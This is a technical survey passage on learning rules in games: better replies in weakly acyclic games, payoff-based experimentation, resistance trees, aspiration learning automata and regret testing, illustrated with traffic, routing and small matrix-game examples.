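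In the example above, suppose an agent with better replies chooses uniformly among them and its current action. The longest of the shortest paths starts at (D, C) and runs through (D, L), (M, L), (M, C) and (U, C) to (U, R). Its five steps have probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/96. The average wait is therefore at most 5 × 96 = 480 stages. Solving the Markov chain exactly gives an average of 33 stages from (D, C) and fewer from every other cell.

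### Whether the path condition is necessary

If agents move one at a time, weak acyclicity is necessary as well as sufficient for better-reply play to converge to an equilibrium. If no path of better replies leads from a joint action to an equilibrium, play that starts there cannot reach one, whatever the probabilities of the moves. Pal and La (2015) studied a simple better-reply rule in continuous time, in which agents revise at random moments and so almost never together. They proved that play converges almost surely to an equilibrium if and only if the game is weakly acyclic.

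Agents that can move at the same time sometimes escape a loop that would trap them if they took turns. Suppose the two drivers share their roads with a signal controller that has three settings. Under the neutral setting, the roads work as before. The north setting makes the north road quicker for each driver whatever the other does, and the south setting does the same for the south road. The controller ranks the south setting first when both drivers are on the south road and last otherwise. It prefers neutral to north when both are on the north road, and north to neutral when they are on different roads.

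Suppose both drivers start on the north road and the controller starts in the neutral setting. If the agents take turns, one driver moves south, the controller switches to the north setting, the driver comes back, and the controller returns to neutral. They never reach the game's only pure equilibrium, with both drivers on the south road and the controller in the south setting. But if both drivers happen to switch on the same day, the controller may choose the south setting before either turns back. Better replies with inertia therefore converge in this game, although it is not weakly acyclic by the usual definition.

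*Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* avoids the mismatch by letting several agents move at each step of a path. When defined with these paths, weakly acyclic games are the largest class in which better replies with inertia are sure to converge. To converge in games outside this class, agents must sometimes switch to actions that are not better replies, as in the random-search rules of a later section.

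### Adaptive play

Young introduced weakly acyclic games together with a learning rule called adaptive play. Each agent remembers the last m stages, draws a random sample of k of them, and plays a best reply to the action frequencies in its sample. The rule's randomness comes from this incomplete information.

Suppose the two drivers remember six days and sample two, and that both have gone north on all six. Every sample shows the other driver on the north road, so both go south on the seventh day. On the eighth day, each driver has a 1/3 chance of drawing a sample that includes the day before. A driver who does so sees the other on the south road on one of the two sampled days, and north is then the best reply. Otherwise the driver goes south again. The two samples are independent, so the drivers take different roads with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Once they have taken different roads,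 each keeping to the same one, for six days in a row, each driver's best reply to every possible sample is to stay on that road.

Young proved that if the sample is small enough relative to the memory, adaptive play settles at an equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that is weakly acyclic in his sense. He called this equilibrium a convention because he meant the rule to explain how a population comes to share one. His theorem does not cover the 3-by-3 game above, because the better reply that leads out of the loop is not a best reply to the other agent's last action.

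### A potential that rises along some paths

A potential is a function on joint actions that rises with every better reply. A weak potential only has to rise with at least one better reply from each joint action that is not an equilibrium. Milchtaich gives a short proof that a game is weakly acyclic if and only if it has a weak potential.

If P exists, agents who make only the moves that raise it must end at an equilibrium, for the same reason as in a potential game. In the other direction, let P be minus the number of moves in the shortest path of better replies to an equilibrium. The first move along such a path always raises P by 1. For the 3-by-3 game this gives:

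| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **M** | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| **D** | −4 | −5 | −1 |

Three of the four moves in the loop raise P, and the fourth, from (M, C) to (D, C), lowers it from −2 to −5. If agent 1 never moved to D while agent 2 was playing C, no loop would be left, and better replies in any order would end at the equilibrium. Milchtaich calls a restriction like this a priority rule, and weakly acyclic games are those in which some priority rule removes every loop without leaving play stuck outside an equilibrium. A designer has to know the whole game to write such a rule. Inertia doesn't require that knowledge, because agents that choose at random will eventually follow a path along which P rises.

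### When the order of moves matters

Fabrikant and colleagues describe an example from internet routing. Three networks send traffic to one destination, either directly or through each other. Network 1 likes the route through 3 and then 2 best, then its direct link, then the route through 3 alone. Network 2 likes the route through 1 and then 3 best, then its direct link, then the route through 1 alone. Network 3 likes the route through 2 and then 1 best, then its direct link, then the route through 2 alone. No network can use any other route. The only equilibrium is for all three to use their direct links, but best replies can also go round a loop of six joint actions:

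| Network 1 sends to | Network 2 sends to | Network 3 sends to | Next move in the loop | Move that would end the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destination | 1 | 2 | network 2 | none |
| destination | destination | 2 | network 1 | network 3 |
| 3 | destination | 2 | network 3 | none |
| 3 | destination | destination | network 2 | network 1 |
| 3 | 1 | destination | network 1 | none |
| destination | 1 | destination | network 3 | network 2 |

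The networks in the fourth column come in the order 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 3. If they take turns in that order, each makes a best reply every time and they never settle. In three of the six rows, two networks can gain by moving, and a move by one of them would end the loop. If chance decides which of the two moves, with even odds, the chance of completing a full lap is 1/8. In a weakly acyclic game, a fixed rotation can therefore be worse than a random order.

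Games played in sequence, where every agent sees all earlier moves, are also weakly acyclic. Agents in these games can still cycle. Suppose agent 1 moves first and agent 2 has a plan for each of two possible first moves. Agent 2 may improve its plan for the move agent 1 makes and, for no benefit, worsen its plan for the other move. Agent 1 then switches to the other move to exploit the worse plan, and the two can continue like this forever. Milchtaich shows that such cycles cannot occur if agents make no needless changes. Certain congestion games in which each driver has a different cost function, as when lorries lose more time than cars on a crowded road, are weakly acyclic too.

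### Conditions on smaller games

Mirrokni and Skopalik proved that deciding whether a game is weakly acyclic is PSPACE-complete for several kinds of game with short descriptions, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Fabrikant and colleagues, who cite this proof, therefore looked for sufficient conditions for weak acyclicity in a game's subgames, the smaller games left after removing some of the agents' actions.

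Their main theorem is that if every subgame has exactly one pure equilibrium, the game is weakly acyclic, even when agents move only by best replies. The proof is by induction, from smaller subgames to larger ones. Suppose every proper subgame is weakly acyclic under best replies, but in the game itself best replies from some joint action s never reach the equilibrium. The next step is to consider the subgame containing only the actions that appear in joint actions reachable from s.

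If this subgame contains the equilibrium, then play from s can reach a joint action in which some agent j uses its equilibrium action. With j's action fixed, the remaining game is smaller and has the same equilibrium, so best replies by the other agents lead there, which contradicts the assumption. If the subgame does not contain the equilibrium, it is smaller than the whole game and has its own equilibrium, which best replies from s can reach. That joint action is not an equilibrium of the whole game, so some agent has a best reply that leads out of the subgame. This is also a contradiction, because the subgame includes every action that play from s can reach.

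Having at least one equilibrium in every subgame is a weaker condition, and the gap matters. It is enough for two agents, as Takahashi and Yamamori had shown. For three agents who are never indifferent, it is enough if one has two actions and another has at most three. In larger games it can fail. Fabrikant and colleagues give a counterexample that works with only four agents and two actions each. The agents sit in a ring, and each is either in or out:

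- If all four are in, each gets 4.
- If one agent is in, everyone gets 3 except the next agent round the ring, who gets 2.
- If two neighbours are in, everyone gets 3 except the earlier of the two, who gets 2.
- Otherwise, agents who are in get 1 and agents who are out get 0.

When only agent 1 is in, agent 2 gains by joining. Agent 1 then gains by leaving, so agent 2 is in alone. Agent 3 joins next, and so on round the ring. Only one agent can gain at each step, and these moves never reach the outcome where all four are in, although it is the best one for everybody. Removing any agent's "in" action breaks the loop at that agent and creates an equilibrium there, which is why every subgame has one. The extra equilibria in the subgames make the loop possible here, although they might be expected to make convergence easier.

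### How common the property is

Weak acyclicity is hard to check, which raises the question of how often it holds. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* considers generic games, in which no agent is ever indifferent between two of its actions. It calls a game connected if best replies can lead from every joint action that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. This is stronger than weak acyclicity under best replies, which requires a path to at least one pure equilibrium.

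The main theorem, by Johnston, Savery, Scott and Tarbush, concerns games with many agents. There are constants c and δ such that, if none of the n agents has more than δ√(n/log n) actions, at least a fraction 1 − e^(−cn) of the generic games with a pure equilibrium are connected. The proof draws a game at random. For each agent and each combination of the others' actions, one action is the agent's best reply. With many agents, a typical joint action contains best replies for a fair number of them but not for many others, so many best-reply arrows lead into it and many lead out. Nearly all joint actions are typical in this sense, and they can all reach one another. The rest of the proof shows that the unusual joint actions, including the equilibria, are attached to this large set.

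Games without any loop of best replies become rare as the number of agents n grows, with a share of at most e^(−cn2^n). For example, with ten agents and two actions each, fixing the actions of eight agents leaves the other two with a 2-by-2 game. Two of the 16 equally likely patterns of preferences in that game are loops like matching pennies, a chance of 1/8. There are 256 ways to fix the eight actions, and each gives an independent 2-by-2 game, so the chance that none of them has a loop is (7/8)^256, or about 10^(−15). By this way of counting, almost no games have a potential, because potential games have no such loops, but almost all games with an equilibrium are weakly acyclic.

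Connectedness also simplifies the analysis when agents make mistakes. One mistake is enough to move play off an equilibrium, and best replies alone can then take it to any other. An analyst can therefore find the stochastically stable states by comparing how hard each equilibrium is to leave, without adding up the difficulty of each step along longer routes between equilibria.

### Few agents with many actions

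The theorem requires the number of agents to be large relative to the number of actions. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed number of agents whose action sets grow. Among games that have a pure equilibrium, the share that are connected tends to zero with two agents, about 98.7 per cent with three, and about 99.998 per cent with four.

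Two agents are a special case because after the first moves, at most one of them wants to change at any time, so their best replies follow a single path. If each agent has K actions and the payoffs are random, each move reaches an equilibrium with probability 1/K. But play typically returns to a row or column it has already visited after on the order of √K moves, and from then on it repeats itself forever. Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, show that the chance of reaching an equilibrium is at most 1/K + √(π/K). This bound is 19 per cent for K = 100 and under 2 per cent for K = 10,000, although about 63 per cent of these games have a pure equilibrium.

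Amiet et al. prove that in the same games, when K is large, agents that pick at random among all their better replies almost certainly reach an equilibrium whenever one exists. In these large games, as in the 3-by-3 game, a modest improvement leads out of a loop that best replies never leave. This is a strong reason for a designer with two agents and many actions to prefer better replies.

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) count the loops in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*. With independent random payoffs and K actions per agent, a large game has on average one pure equilibrium and 0.5 loops of four joint actions like the one in the example. Its longest loop has length of order √K. If the two agents always receive the same payoff, there are no loops, and the average number of pure equilibria is K²/(2K − 1), or about 50 when K is 100. Zero-sum games have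 as many loops as games with independent payoffs but almost never have a pure equilibrium.

This dependence on the type of game limits what an engineer can conclude from the counting results. They give every ranking of outcomes equal weight, but designers don't choose payoffs at random. Traffic games have a potential, which makes them vanishingly rare in the count, yet they are among the games that designers use most. The theorems also exclude games with ties, which are common in engineering, as when a sensor gains equally from watching either of two empty areas. The theorems don't give the time to reach an equilibrium either. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* suggests that best replies with inertia probably take time that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

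## Learning from one's own payoff by small experiments

Better replies with inertia reach an equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game, but an agent must know which of its actions are better replies. An agent that sees only its own payoff can find out by trying different actions. Marden and colleagues used this idea to design three rules, one for agents that all receive the same payoff, one for weakly acyclic games, and one for weakly acyclic games with noisy payoffs.

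### Safe experimentation

The first rule is for identical-interest games. Each agent stores a baseline action and the highest payoff it has received. At each stage it plays its baseline action with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it plays one of its actions at random. If it receives more than its stored maximum, the action it just played becomes its baseline and the payoff becomes the new maximum.

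By the theorem, for any p < 1, if ε is small enough, the agents play a joint action with the highest possible payoff with probability at least p at every sufficiently late stage. At each stage there is some fixed positive chance that every agent picks its part of such a joint action, so eventually they all do. Because they share one payoff, they all see a new maximum at the same stage and together adopt the actions that produced it. No later payoff can be higher, so their baseline actions then stay the same, and at each later stage all n agents play them with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ten agents and p = 0.95, ε = 0.005 is small enough.

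Marden and colleagues suggest lowering the exploration rate over time as t^(−1/n), where t is the stage and n is the number of agents. The rate falls slowly enough that the agents are certain to find the best joint action, but with ten agents it is still 25 per cent after a million stages.

The two drivers show why the rule needs a common payoff. A driver who has once had the north road to itself remembers a 10-minute trip and keeps north as its baseline action forever, because no trip is shorter. Suppose driver 1 normally goes north and driver 2 south, and one day both experiment and swap roads. Driver 2 gets the 10-minute trip and adopts north, while driver 1 stays with north. From then on both normally take the north road and spend 20 minutes. This outcome is certain, because each driver will have the north road to itself at some point.

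### Simple experimentation

The second rule replaces the highest payoff with a baseline payoff that the agent keeps up to date. The agent chooses its action as before and then does one of three things:

- If it experimented and received more than its baseline payoff, the new action and the new payoff become its baseline.
- If it experimented and received the same or less, it keeps its old baseline action and payoff.
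- If it played its baseline action, it keeps the action and replaces the baseline payoff with the payoff it has just received.

The third step lets the two drivers separate. After a day together on the north road, both have a baseline payoff of −20. The first driver to try the south road alone gets −15, which is higher than the baseline, and so stays there.

In the 3-by-3 game of the previous section, best replies can cycle forever through four cells. Suppose the agents start in one of them, (M, L), and only one agent experiments at a time:

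| Baseline actions | Baseline payoffs | Experiment | Payoffs received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (M, L) | 1, 0 | agent 2 tries C | 0, 1 | agent 2 adopts C |
| (M, C) | 0, 1 | agent 1 tries U | 0.1, 0 | agent 1 adopts U |
| (U, C) | 0.1, 0 | agent 2 tries R | 1, 1 | agent 2 adopts R |
| (U, R) | 1, 1 | – | – | equilibrium |

In the first row, agent 1 does nothing new, but its baseline payoff falls from 1 to 0 because agent 2 has moved, so agent 1 accepts a payoff of 0.1 in the second row. Under safe experimentation, its baseline would still be 1 and it would reject U.

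But at (M, C), agent 1 is as likely to try D as U, and D gives it a payoff of 1 and keeps play on the loop. At (U, C), agent 1 may again move to D before agent 2 tries R. Each time the agents reach (M, C), they therefore have a 1/4 chance of reaching the equilibrium before they go round again. With ε at 3 per cent, the agents take roughly 1,300 stages on average to get from (M, L) to (U, R), and they repeat their baseline actions in most of them.

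The guarantee has the same form as the one for safe experimentation, but it holds for every finite weakly acyclic game and ensures only a pure equilibrium, not the best joint action. Because the agents sometimes leave an equilibrium, the proof must show that they leave equilibria much less often than they find them.

### Resistance trees

The proof uses a general theorem on Markov chains with small disturbances. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved it to work out which equilibrium of a coordination game a population plays almost all the time when mistakes are rare. The resistance of a transition, as before, is the power of ε that gives the size of its probability. The method has four steps:

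1. Find the recurrent classes of the process with ε = 0, in which nobody experiments.
2. For each pair of classes i and j, find the path from i to j whose resistances have the smallest sum. Call this sum ρ_ij.
3. Draw each class as a point. A tree rooted at j has one arrow leaving every point except j, and following the arrows from any point leads to j. The resistance of the tree is the sum of ρ over its arrows.
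4. The stochastic potential of j is the smallest resistance of any tree rooted at j.

The stochastically stable states are those in the classes with the lowest stochastic potential. Stochastic potential is unrelated to the potential φ of a potential game.

The theorem follows from an exact formula for the stationary distribution. The long-run probability of a state is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at it. Each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. A tree with resistance r contributes a term of order ε^r, so the trees with the smallest r dominate the sum when ε is small.

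For the two drivers, a state consists of both baseline actions and both baseline payoffs. If nobody experiments, the baseline payoffs are correct after one day and nothing changes again, so each pair of roads is a recurrent class of its own. The drivers never reach "both south" unless they start there, because a driver adopts south only after a 15-minute trip, which means the other driver took the north road that day and has north as its baseline action. The remaining pairs are NN, NS and SN, with driver 1's road first.

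Leaving NN takes one experiment, because a driver who tries the south road saves 5 minutes and stays. Leaving the equilibrium NS takes two, which can happen in two ways:

- Driver 1 tries the south road, so both drivers take 25 minutes. Driver 1 goes back north, but driver 2 now has a baseline payoff of −25. If driver 2 tries the north road the next day, it takes 20 minutes and adopts it.
- Both drivers experiment on the same day and swap roads. Driver 2 gets a 10-minute trip and adopts north, while driver 1 keeps it.

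Both ways lead to NN. The cheapest trees are:

| Root | Arrows, with their resistances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| NS | SN → NN (2), NN → NS (1) | 3 |
| SN | NS → NN (2), NN → SN (1) | 3 |
| NN | NS → NN (2), SN → NN (2) | 4 |

The two equilibria have the lowest stochastic potential, so they are the stochastically stable states. The stochastic potential of NN is one unit higher, so its long-run probability is of order ε. With ε at 2 per cent, both drivers have north as their baseline action on about 1 per cent of days. Experiments disturb an equilibrium on about another 2 per cent of days, so the drivers are at an equilibrium on about 97 per cent of days.

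### The proof for weakly acyclic games

The general proof uses the same comparison. Each step along a path of better replies to an equilibrium has resistance 1 because it requires one experiment, by the agent who improves at that step.

One experiment is never enough to leave an equilibrium. The agent that experiments receives no more than before, so it goes back to its baseline action. Its experiment may change the other agents' baseline payoffs, but these return to their previous values if everyone plays their baseline action at the next stage. Leaving requires either two agents to experiment at once or some agent to experiment again before the payoffs recover, so the resistance of leaving is at least 2.

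Now suppose that a tree with the smallest total resistance is rooted at a joint action a that is not an equilibrium. We add the arrows of a better-reply path from a to an equilibrium a*, each with resistance 1. Every state on the path except a already had an arrow leaving it, so we remove those old arrows. Each of them had a resistance of at least 1, and the one leaving a* had at least 2. The result is a tree rooted at a* with a smaller total resistance, which is a contradiction. For the drivers, adding NN → NS and removing NS → NN turns the tree with resistance 4 into one with resistance 3.

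An equilibrium can be harder to leave than the proof requires. In the 3-by-3 game, leaving (U, R) takes three experiments. For example, for agent 1 to leave U, agent 2 must first experiment, which lowers agent 1's baseline payoff, and then both must experiment together at the next stage.

If there are several equilibria, the theorem does not identify which one the agents will favour. That depends on the resistance trees, and a poor equilibrium can have the tree with the least total resistance.

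### Ties, crowds and other games

Payoff ties do not affect the theorem, because an agent adopts a new action only if it pays strictly more. In Nash's example, where two agents get 1 if both choose a and 0 otherwise, an agent that tries a at (b, b) still gets 0 and goes back. The agents leave (b, b) only when both try a at the same stage. They never leave (a, a), because b always pays 0, so they end up there. Ties matter on the way to an equilibrium, because a path of better replies can't include a move between equal payoffs.

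Simple experimentation can work even in a game that is not weakly acyclic, such as the 3-by-3 game with the 0.1 changed to 0. The agents can leave the loop in that game by experimenting together at (M, C), a step with resistance 2, while leaving the equilibrium still takes three experiments. The stochastic potential of (U, R) is 9, and that of every other cell is at least 10.

In other games the rule fails. In Hart and Mas-Colell's 3-by-3 game, two experiments are enough to leave the only equilibrium, (γ, γ). If agent 1 tries α, it still gets 1 and goes back to γ, but agent 2's baseline payoff drops to 0. If agent 2 then tries α at the next stage, it gets 1 and adopts α. Reaching (γ, γ) takes at least three experiments, because in every other cell one of the agents receives 1, the highest payoff in the game. The stochastic potential is therefore at least 10 for the equilibrium but 9 for each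 of the four cells that use only α and β, so the agents spend less time at the equilibrium as ε gets smaller.

The wider class of games in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* is meant for agents that experiment only when they are not playing a best reply. An agent using simple experimentation cannot tell whether it is playing a best reply.

Experimentation is also a problem when there are many agents, because at least one of them is often experimenting. In their traffic simulation, Marden and colleagues had 1,000 vehicles choosing among four routes, with ε at 0.25 per cent. Even if the baseline routes form an equilibrium, at least one vehicle is off its usual route in about 85 per cent of stages. For exact equilibrium in 95 per cent of stages, ε would have to be below 0.007 per cent, and vehicles would then hardly ever try another route. This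 may not matter in traffic, since two cars in a thousand changing routes barely affect anyone's travel time. It would matter in a game where one agent's action can change everyone's payoff.

### Sample experimentation

With noisy payoffs, an agent can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose each driver's daily travel time is equally likely to be 4 minutes longer or 4 minutes shorter than it would be without noise. Driver 2 is on the south road, which takes 15 minutes, and tries the north road, which takes 20 with both drivers on it. If yesterday's trip took 19 minutes and today's takes 16, driver 2 adopts north. This happens in a quarter of such experiments, so one experiment can be enough to leave an equilibrium as well as to reach one. The drivers would both have north as their baseline action about one-seventh of the time, however small ε is.

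The third rule, a variant of Foster and Young's regret testing, therefore compares average payoffs. Each exploration phase lasts m stages, and an agent's baseline action stays the same throughout a phase. At each stage the agent plays its baseline action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise plays another action at random. It keeps a running average of the payoffs from each action. At the end of the phase it lists the actions whose average beat the baseline action's by at least a tolerance δ. If the list is empty, it keeps its baseline action. Otherwise, it keeps the baseline action with probability ω, its inertia, and with probability 1 − ω picks a new one at random from the list.

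The theorem again promises an equilibrium with probability at least p at every late stage, in every weakly acyclic game, and holds with or without noise of mean zero. The inertia ω can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. Let d be a number smaller than the difference between any two unequal payoffs of the same agent, with payoffs scaled to span a range of at most 1. The tolerance must lie between 0 and d, the experiment rate must satisfy

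0 < 1 − (1 − ε)^n < min{(d − δ)/4, δ/4, 1 − p}

and the phases must be long enough.

The tolerance has to separate real improvements from two kinds of error in the average payoffs. The first is noise, which longer phases reduce. The second comes from other agents' experiments, because the average includes payoffs from stages when someone else was not playing their baseline action. Longer phases do not remove this second error, so ε has to be small.

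In the 3-by-3 game, the smallest difference between payoffs is 0.1, so d can be just under 0.1. With δ at 0.05 and p at 0.95, ε must be below about 0.6 per cent. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 1,000 trials is typically off by about 0.01, which is small enough. But an agent needs about 330,000 stages to try each alternative 1,000 times. A tolerance of 0.2 would allow shorter phases, but agent 1 would no longer count the move from M to U as an improvement, and the agents would stay on the loop. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how small the differences between payoffs can be, which simple experimentation does not require.

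When the phases are long, each agent's list almost always contains exactly its better replies to the others' baseline actions. The baseline actions then follow better replies with inertia from one phase to the next, and in a weakly acyclic game the only recurrent classes of this process are the pure equilibria. The small disturbance in this proof is the chance that an agent's list is wrong.

### A stable setting in which to measure

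An agent's averages are useful only if the other agents' baseline actions stay the same while it collects them. Exploration phases ensure this if all agents start and end them together, as the proof assumes. But then all agents revise their baseline actions at once, so without inertia two drivers on the same road could keep switching together. Simple experimentation avoids this problem because two agents rarely experiment at the same stage, so they rarely change their baseline actions together.

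Marden and colleagues argue that inertia also makes synchronised phases unnecessary, because there is a positive probability that all agents keep their baseline actions long enough for any one of them to measure its alternatives accurately. They only sketch the proof, and the probability may be tiny. If 100 agents all want to move and each has an inertia of 0.85, the chance that they all stay put at one revision is about 1 in 11 million.

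Agents with more information do not need such phases. Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, studied a continuous-time model in which agents add up the noisy payoffs of each action and favour the actions with the highest totals. This requires each agent to observe a payoff for every action, including those it did not play. They proved that strict equilibria remain stable and attract play that starts nearby, however strong the noise is. The guarantee does not cover play that starts farther away.

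### Reinforcement with an aspiration level

A payoff-based agent can also filter noise by changing its action probabilities gradually. Learning automata store a probability for each action and raise it after the action yields a high payoff. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, points out that noise affects only the size of a small step, so one lucky payoff can't change an agent's behaviour much. An earlier version of the rule had guarantees only in coordination games. The new version adds an aspiration level ρ, a slow running average of the agent's payoffs.

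At each stage the agent draws an action from its probabilities x, or with a small probability ε picks one at random. After receiving payoff u, it updates

x ← x + s · φ · (e − x)

where s is a small step size and e is the strategy that always plays the action it has just taken. If u is at least ρ, then φ = u. If u is lower, then φ = max{h, u + ζ(u − ρ)}, where ζ is a positive constant and h a very small one. The agent then moves ρ slightly towards u, by steps much smaller than s.

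Chasparis tested the rule on a stag hunt, in which two agents do best if both choose A, but choosing A alone is costly:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

The settings were s = 0.06, h = 0.04 and ζ = 30. Suppose both agents always play B, with an aspiration level of 4, and agent 1 tries A. Agent 1 gets 1, so φ falls to its minimum of 0.04, and the probability of A rises from 0 to only 0.24 per cent. Without the aspiration level, it would rise to 6 per cent. If agent 2 is playing B while agent 1 plays A, and agent 2 tries A, it gets 5, which is above its aspiration level of 3, and its probability of A rises to 30 per cent. A second such success raises it to 51 per cent.

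Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, proves that in weakly acyclic games, every stochastically stable state is a pure equilibrium as ε, s and h shrink. There are three further conditions:

- All payoffs must be positive.
- An agent that moves play from an equilibrium to a joint action that is not one must lose by doing so.
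- The noise must be bounded and small.

A designer can meet the first condition by adding a constant to every payoff, but this may change which equilibrium the agents favour.

The proof uses resistance trees with a different measure of resistance. If an agent experiments once with an action that raises its payoff to u, it switches to that action permanently with probability roughly exp(−1.64/(s·u)). If the action lowers its payoff, h replaces u in this formula. In units of 1.64/s, an improvement therefore has resistance 1/u and a move to a worse action has resistance 1/h, which is far larger when h is small.

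In the stag hunt, the lowest-resistance tree rooted at (A, A) has resistance 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/h, and the one rooted at (B, B) has resistance 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/h, so the agents favour (A, A). Without the aspiration level, a move to a worse action also has resistance 1/u. The totals are then 1.4 for (A, A) and 0.78 for (B, B), so the agents favour (B, B).

In ten simulated runs, the share of time at (A, A) approached 100 per cent as the runs grew longer, with or without noise, while the earlier rule rarely played (A, A). This supports the theorem less than it seems to, because under the formula with these settings, an agent that experiments alone at (B, B) has a chance of less than 10^(−280) of switching to A for good. The simulated agents must have reached (A, A) another way, probably from their starting strategies or by experimenting at the same time. The theorem does not account for simultaneous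 experiments because it lets ε go to zero first.

Unlike sample experimentation, the rule with aspiration levels needs no phases or shared clock, but it doesn't always favour better outcomes. In a second simulation, four computing tasks with loads of 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1 each chose one of two processor cores, and each task's payoff was its own speed. Every split with two tasks on each core is an equilibrium. The earlier rule spent most of its time at the balanced splits, which put a load of 2.5 on each core. The rule with aspiration levels gave as much weight to the splits that put both large tasks on one core, with a load of 3, as to the balanced ones.

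## Random search by dissatisfied agents

Under simple experimentation, an agent adopts a new action only if it gives a higher payoff, so the agents can get stuck in a cycle when no path of better replies leads out of it. An agent can instead respond to a poor payoff by trying any action, including ones with lower payoffs. Only dissatisfied agents search this way, though, and reaching an equilibrium may require the others to change their actions too. Each of the following rules therefore needs a way to make satisfied agents change their actions.

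### Waiting for a repetition

Agents cannot simply draw actions at random until they reach a pure equilibrium and then stop, because each can check only whether its own action is a best reply, so no agent knows when to stop. If each agent instead stops as soon as its own action is a best reply, the agents in Hart and Mas-Colell's 3-by-3 game never reach its equilibrium, (γ, γ).

The two-stage rule of Hart and Mas-Colell avoids this by making every agent, even one playing a best reply, draw actions at random until a joint action occurs twice in a row. Everyone sees the repetition, so all the agents check their actions at the same stage, and those playing a best reply repeat it.

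The proof sorts the possible pairs of recent joint actions into four kinds:

| Last two joint actions | What the agents do | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Same, an equilibrium | All repeat | Nothing changes again |
| Different, the latest an equilibrium | All draw at random | They draw the same equilibrium again and settle |
| Different, the latest not an equilibrium | All draw at random | They draw an equilibrium |
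| Same, not an equilibrium | At least one draws at random | The joint action changes |

From any pair, the agents have a positive chance of settling within three stages, so they settle with probability 1.

In the 3-by-3 game, the agents randomly draw (γ, γ) with probability 1/9, and they have to draw it twice in a row. Solving the Markov chain gives an average wait of about 104 stages. The wait grows roughly with the square of the number of joint actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so if only one is an equilibrium, they need on the order of a million stages.

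The cycling rule for mixed equilibria, which repeats a whole block of stages, searches in the same way and therefore favours some equilibria over others. Hart and Mas-Colell note that it is more likely to find equilibria in which the agents mix their actions more evenly. If the two drivers draw roads at random for four days, they match the frequencies of the mixed equilibrium with probability 1/16 and those of the two pure equilibria with a combined probability of 1/128, even though both drivers do worse in the mixed equilibrium.

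### Regret testing

Regret testing, due to Foster and Young, needs neither the others' actions nor a pure equilibrium. Each agent has a current mixed strategy whose probabilities are multiples of 1/h, and follows these steps:

1. For a "day" of s stages, it draws its actions from this strategy.
2. At each stage there is a small probability λ that it picks an action uniformly at random instead.
3. At the end of the day, it compares the average payoff of each action in these random trials with the average payoff of its strategy. The differences are estimates of its regrets.
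4. If any estimate exceeds a tolerance τ, it draws a new strategy at random, and every possible strategy has at least some fixed chance γ. Otherwise it keeps its strategy.

Sample experimentation restricts the redraw to actions that did better in the trials, but regret testers may draw any strategy, however bad.

Matching pennies is an example of a game with no pure equilibrium. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, agent 1 wins if the coins match, probabilities are multiples of 0.1, and τ is 0.15. If the days are long enough for accurate estimates, both agents keep their strategies only when each plays heads with probability 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, which happens in nine of the 121 pairs of strategies.

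Suppose agent 1 plays heads half the time and agent 2 plays heads 80 per cent of the time. Agent 2 has no regret, because both of its actions pay 0.5. Agent 1 also gets 0.5 but would get 0.8 by always playing heads, so it draws a new strategy. If the new strategy is to play heads 70 per cent of the time, agent 1's regret is 0.18 and agent 2's is 0.32. The next day both draw new strategies, with a 9/121 chance of finding a pair that both will keep.

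From a random start, two regret testers take about 44 days on average to find a pair of strategies that satisfies both. They would take about 12 if both redrew whenever either was dissatisfied. Regret testers are slower because a satisfied agent keeps its strategy while the other looks for a reply to it. Foster and Young point out that each agent searches its own strategies at random, but that this does not necessarily produce a systematic search of the pairs.

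Their proof compares how fast the agents find an equilibrium with how fast they leave it. Near an equilibrium, an agent redraws only if its trial results are misleading, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the length of the day. Away from equilibrium, any agent that could gain more than 2τ redraws with probability over one-half. If only one agent could gain that much, it must first draw a strategy that also leaves the other dissatisfied, as agent 1 did above. Then both can redraw at the same time and reach an equilibrium.

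This step can fail if the satisfied agent has a strategy that is almost a best reply to everything, because nothing the other agent does will then give it a regret above τ. Foster and Young therefore require τ to be small compared with the worst-case regret of each strategy, except in games where a strategy is exactly a best reply to everything, which they treat separately. They did not find a game in which the rule fails without this condition. They remove the need for it by slowly tightening all the settings, so that the agents' strategies converge in probability to the set of equilibria in every two-agent game.

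The settings proved sufficient are far from practical. For agents to stay within 0.1 of equilibrium at least 90 per cent of the time in matching pennies, the formulas give a tolerance of 0.0002, about 54,000 strategies per agent, and a day of about 7 × 10^17 stages. At a billion stages per second, one day would last about 21 years. These are worst-case figures. The coarse version above needs much shorter days, but it tolerates gains of up to 0.15.

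Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, extended the method to any number of agents. In their version, an agent occasionally redraws its strategy even when satisfied. They show that in almost every game, dissatisfied agents have a positive chance of drawing strategies that make at least one more agent dissatisfied. Dissatisfaction can therefore spread until all agents are redrawing, and then they have some chance of drawing strategies that are together close to an equilibrium.

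To make the strategies converge permanently, the agents lower the tolerance in steps and lengthen the day at each step. After each step, an agent searches only near its previous strategy unless its regret is large. This restriction keeps each step from restarting the search, which could send the agents far from equilibrium again. Under this procedure, the mixed strategies converge almost surely to an equilibrium in almost every game.

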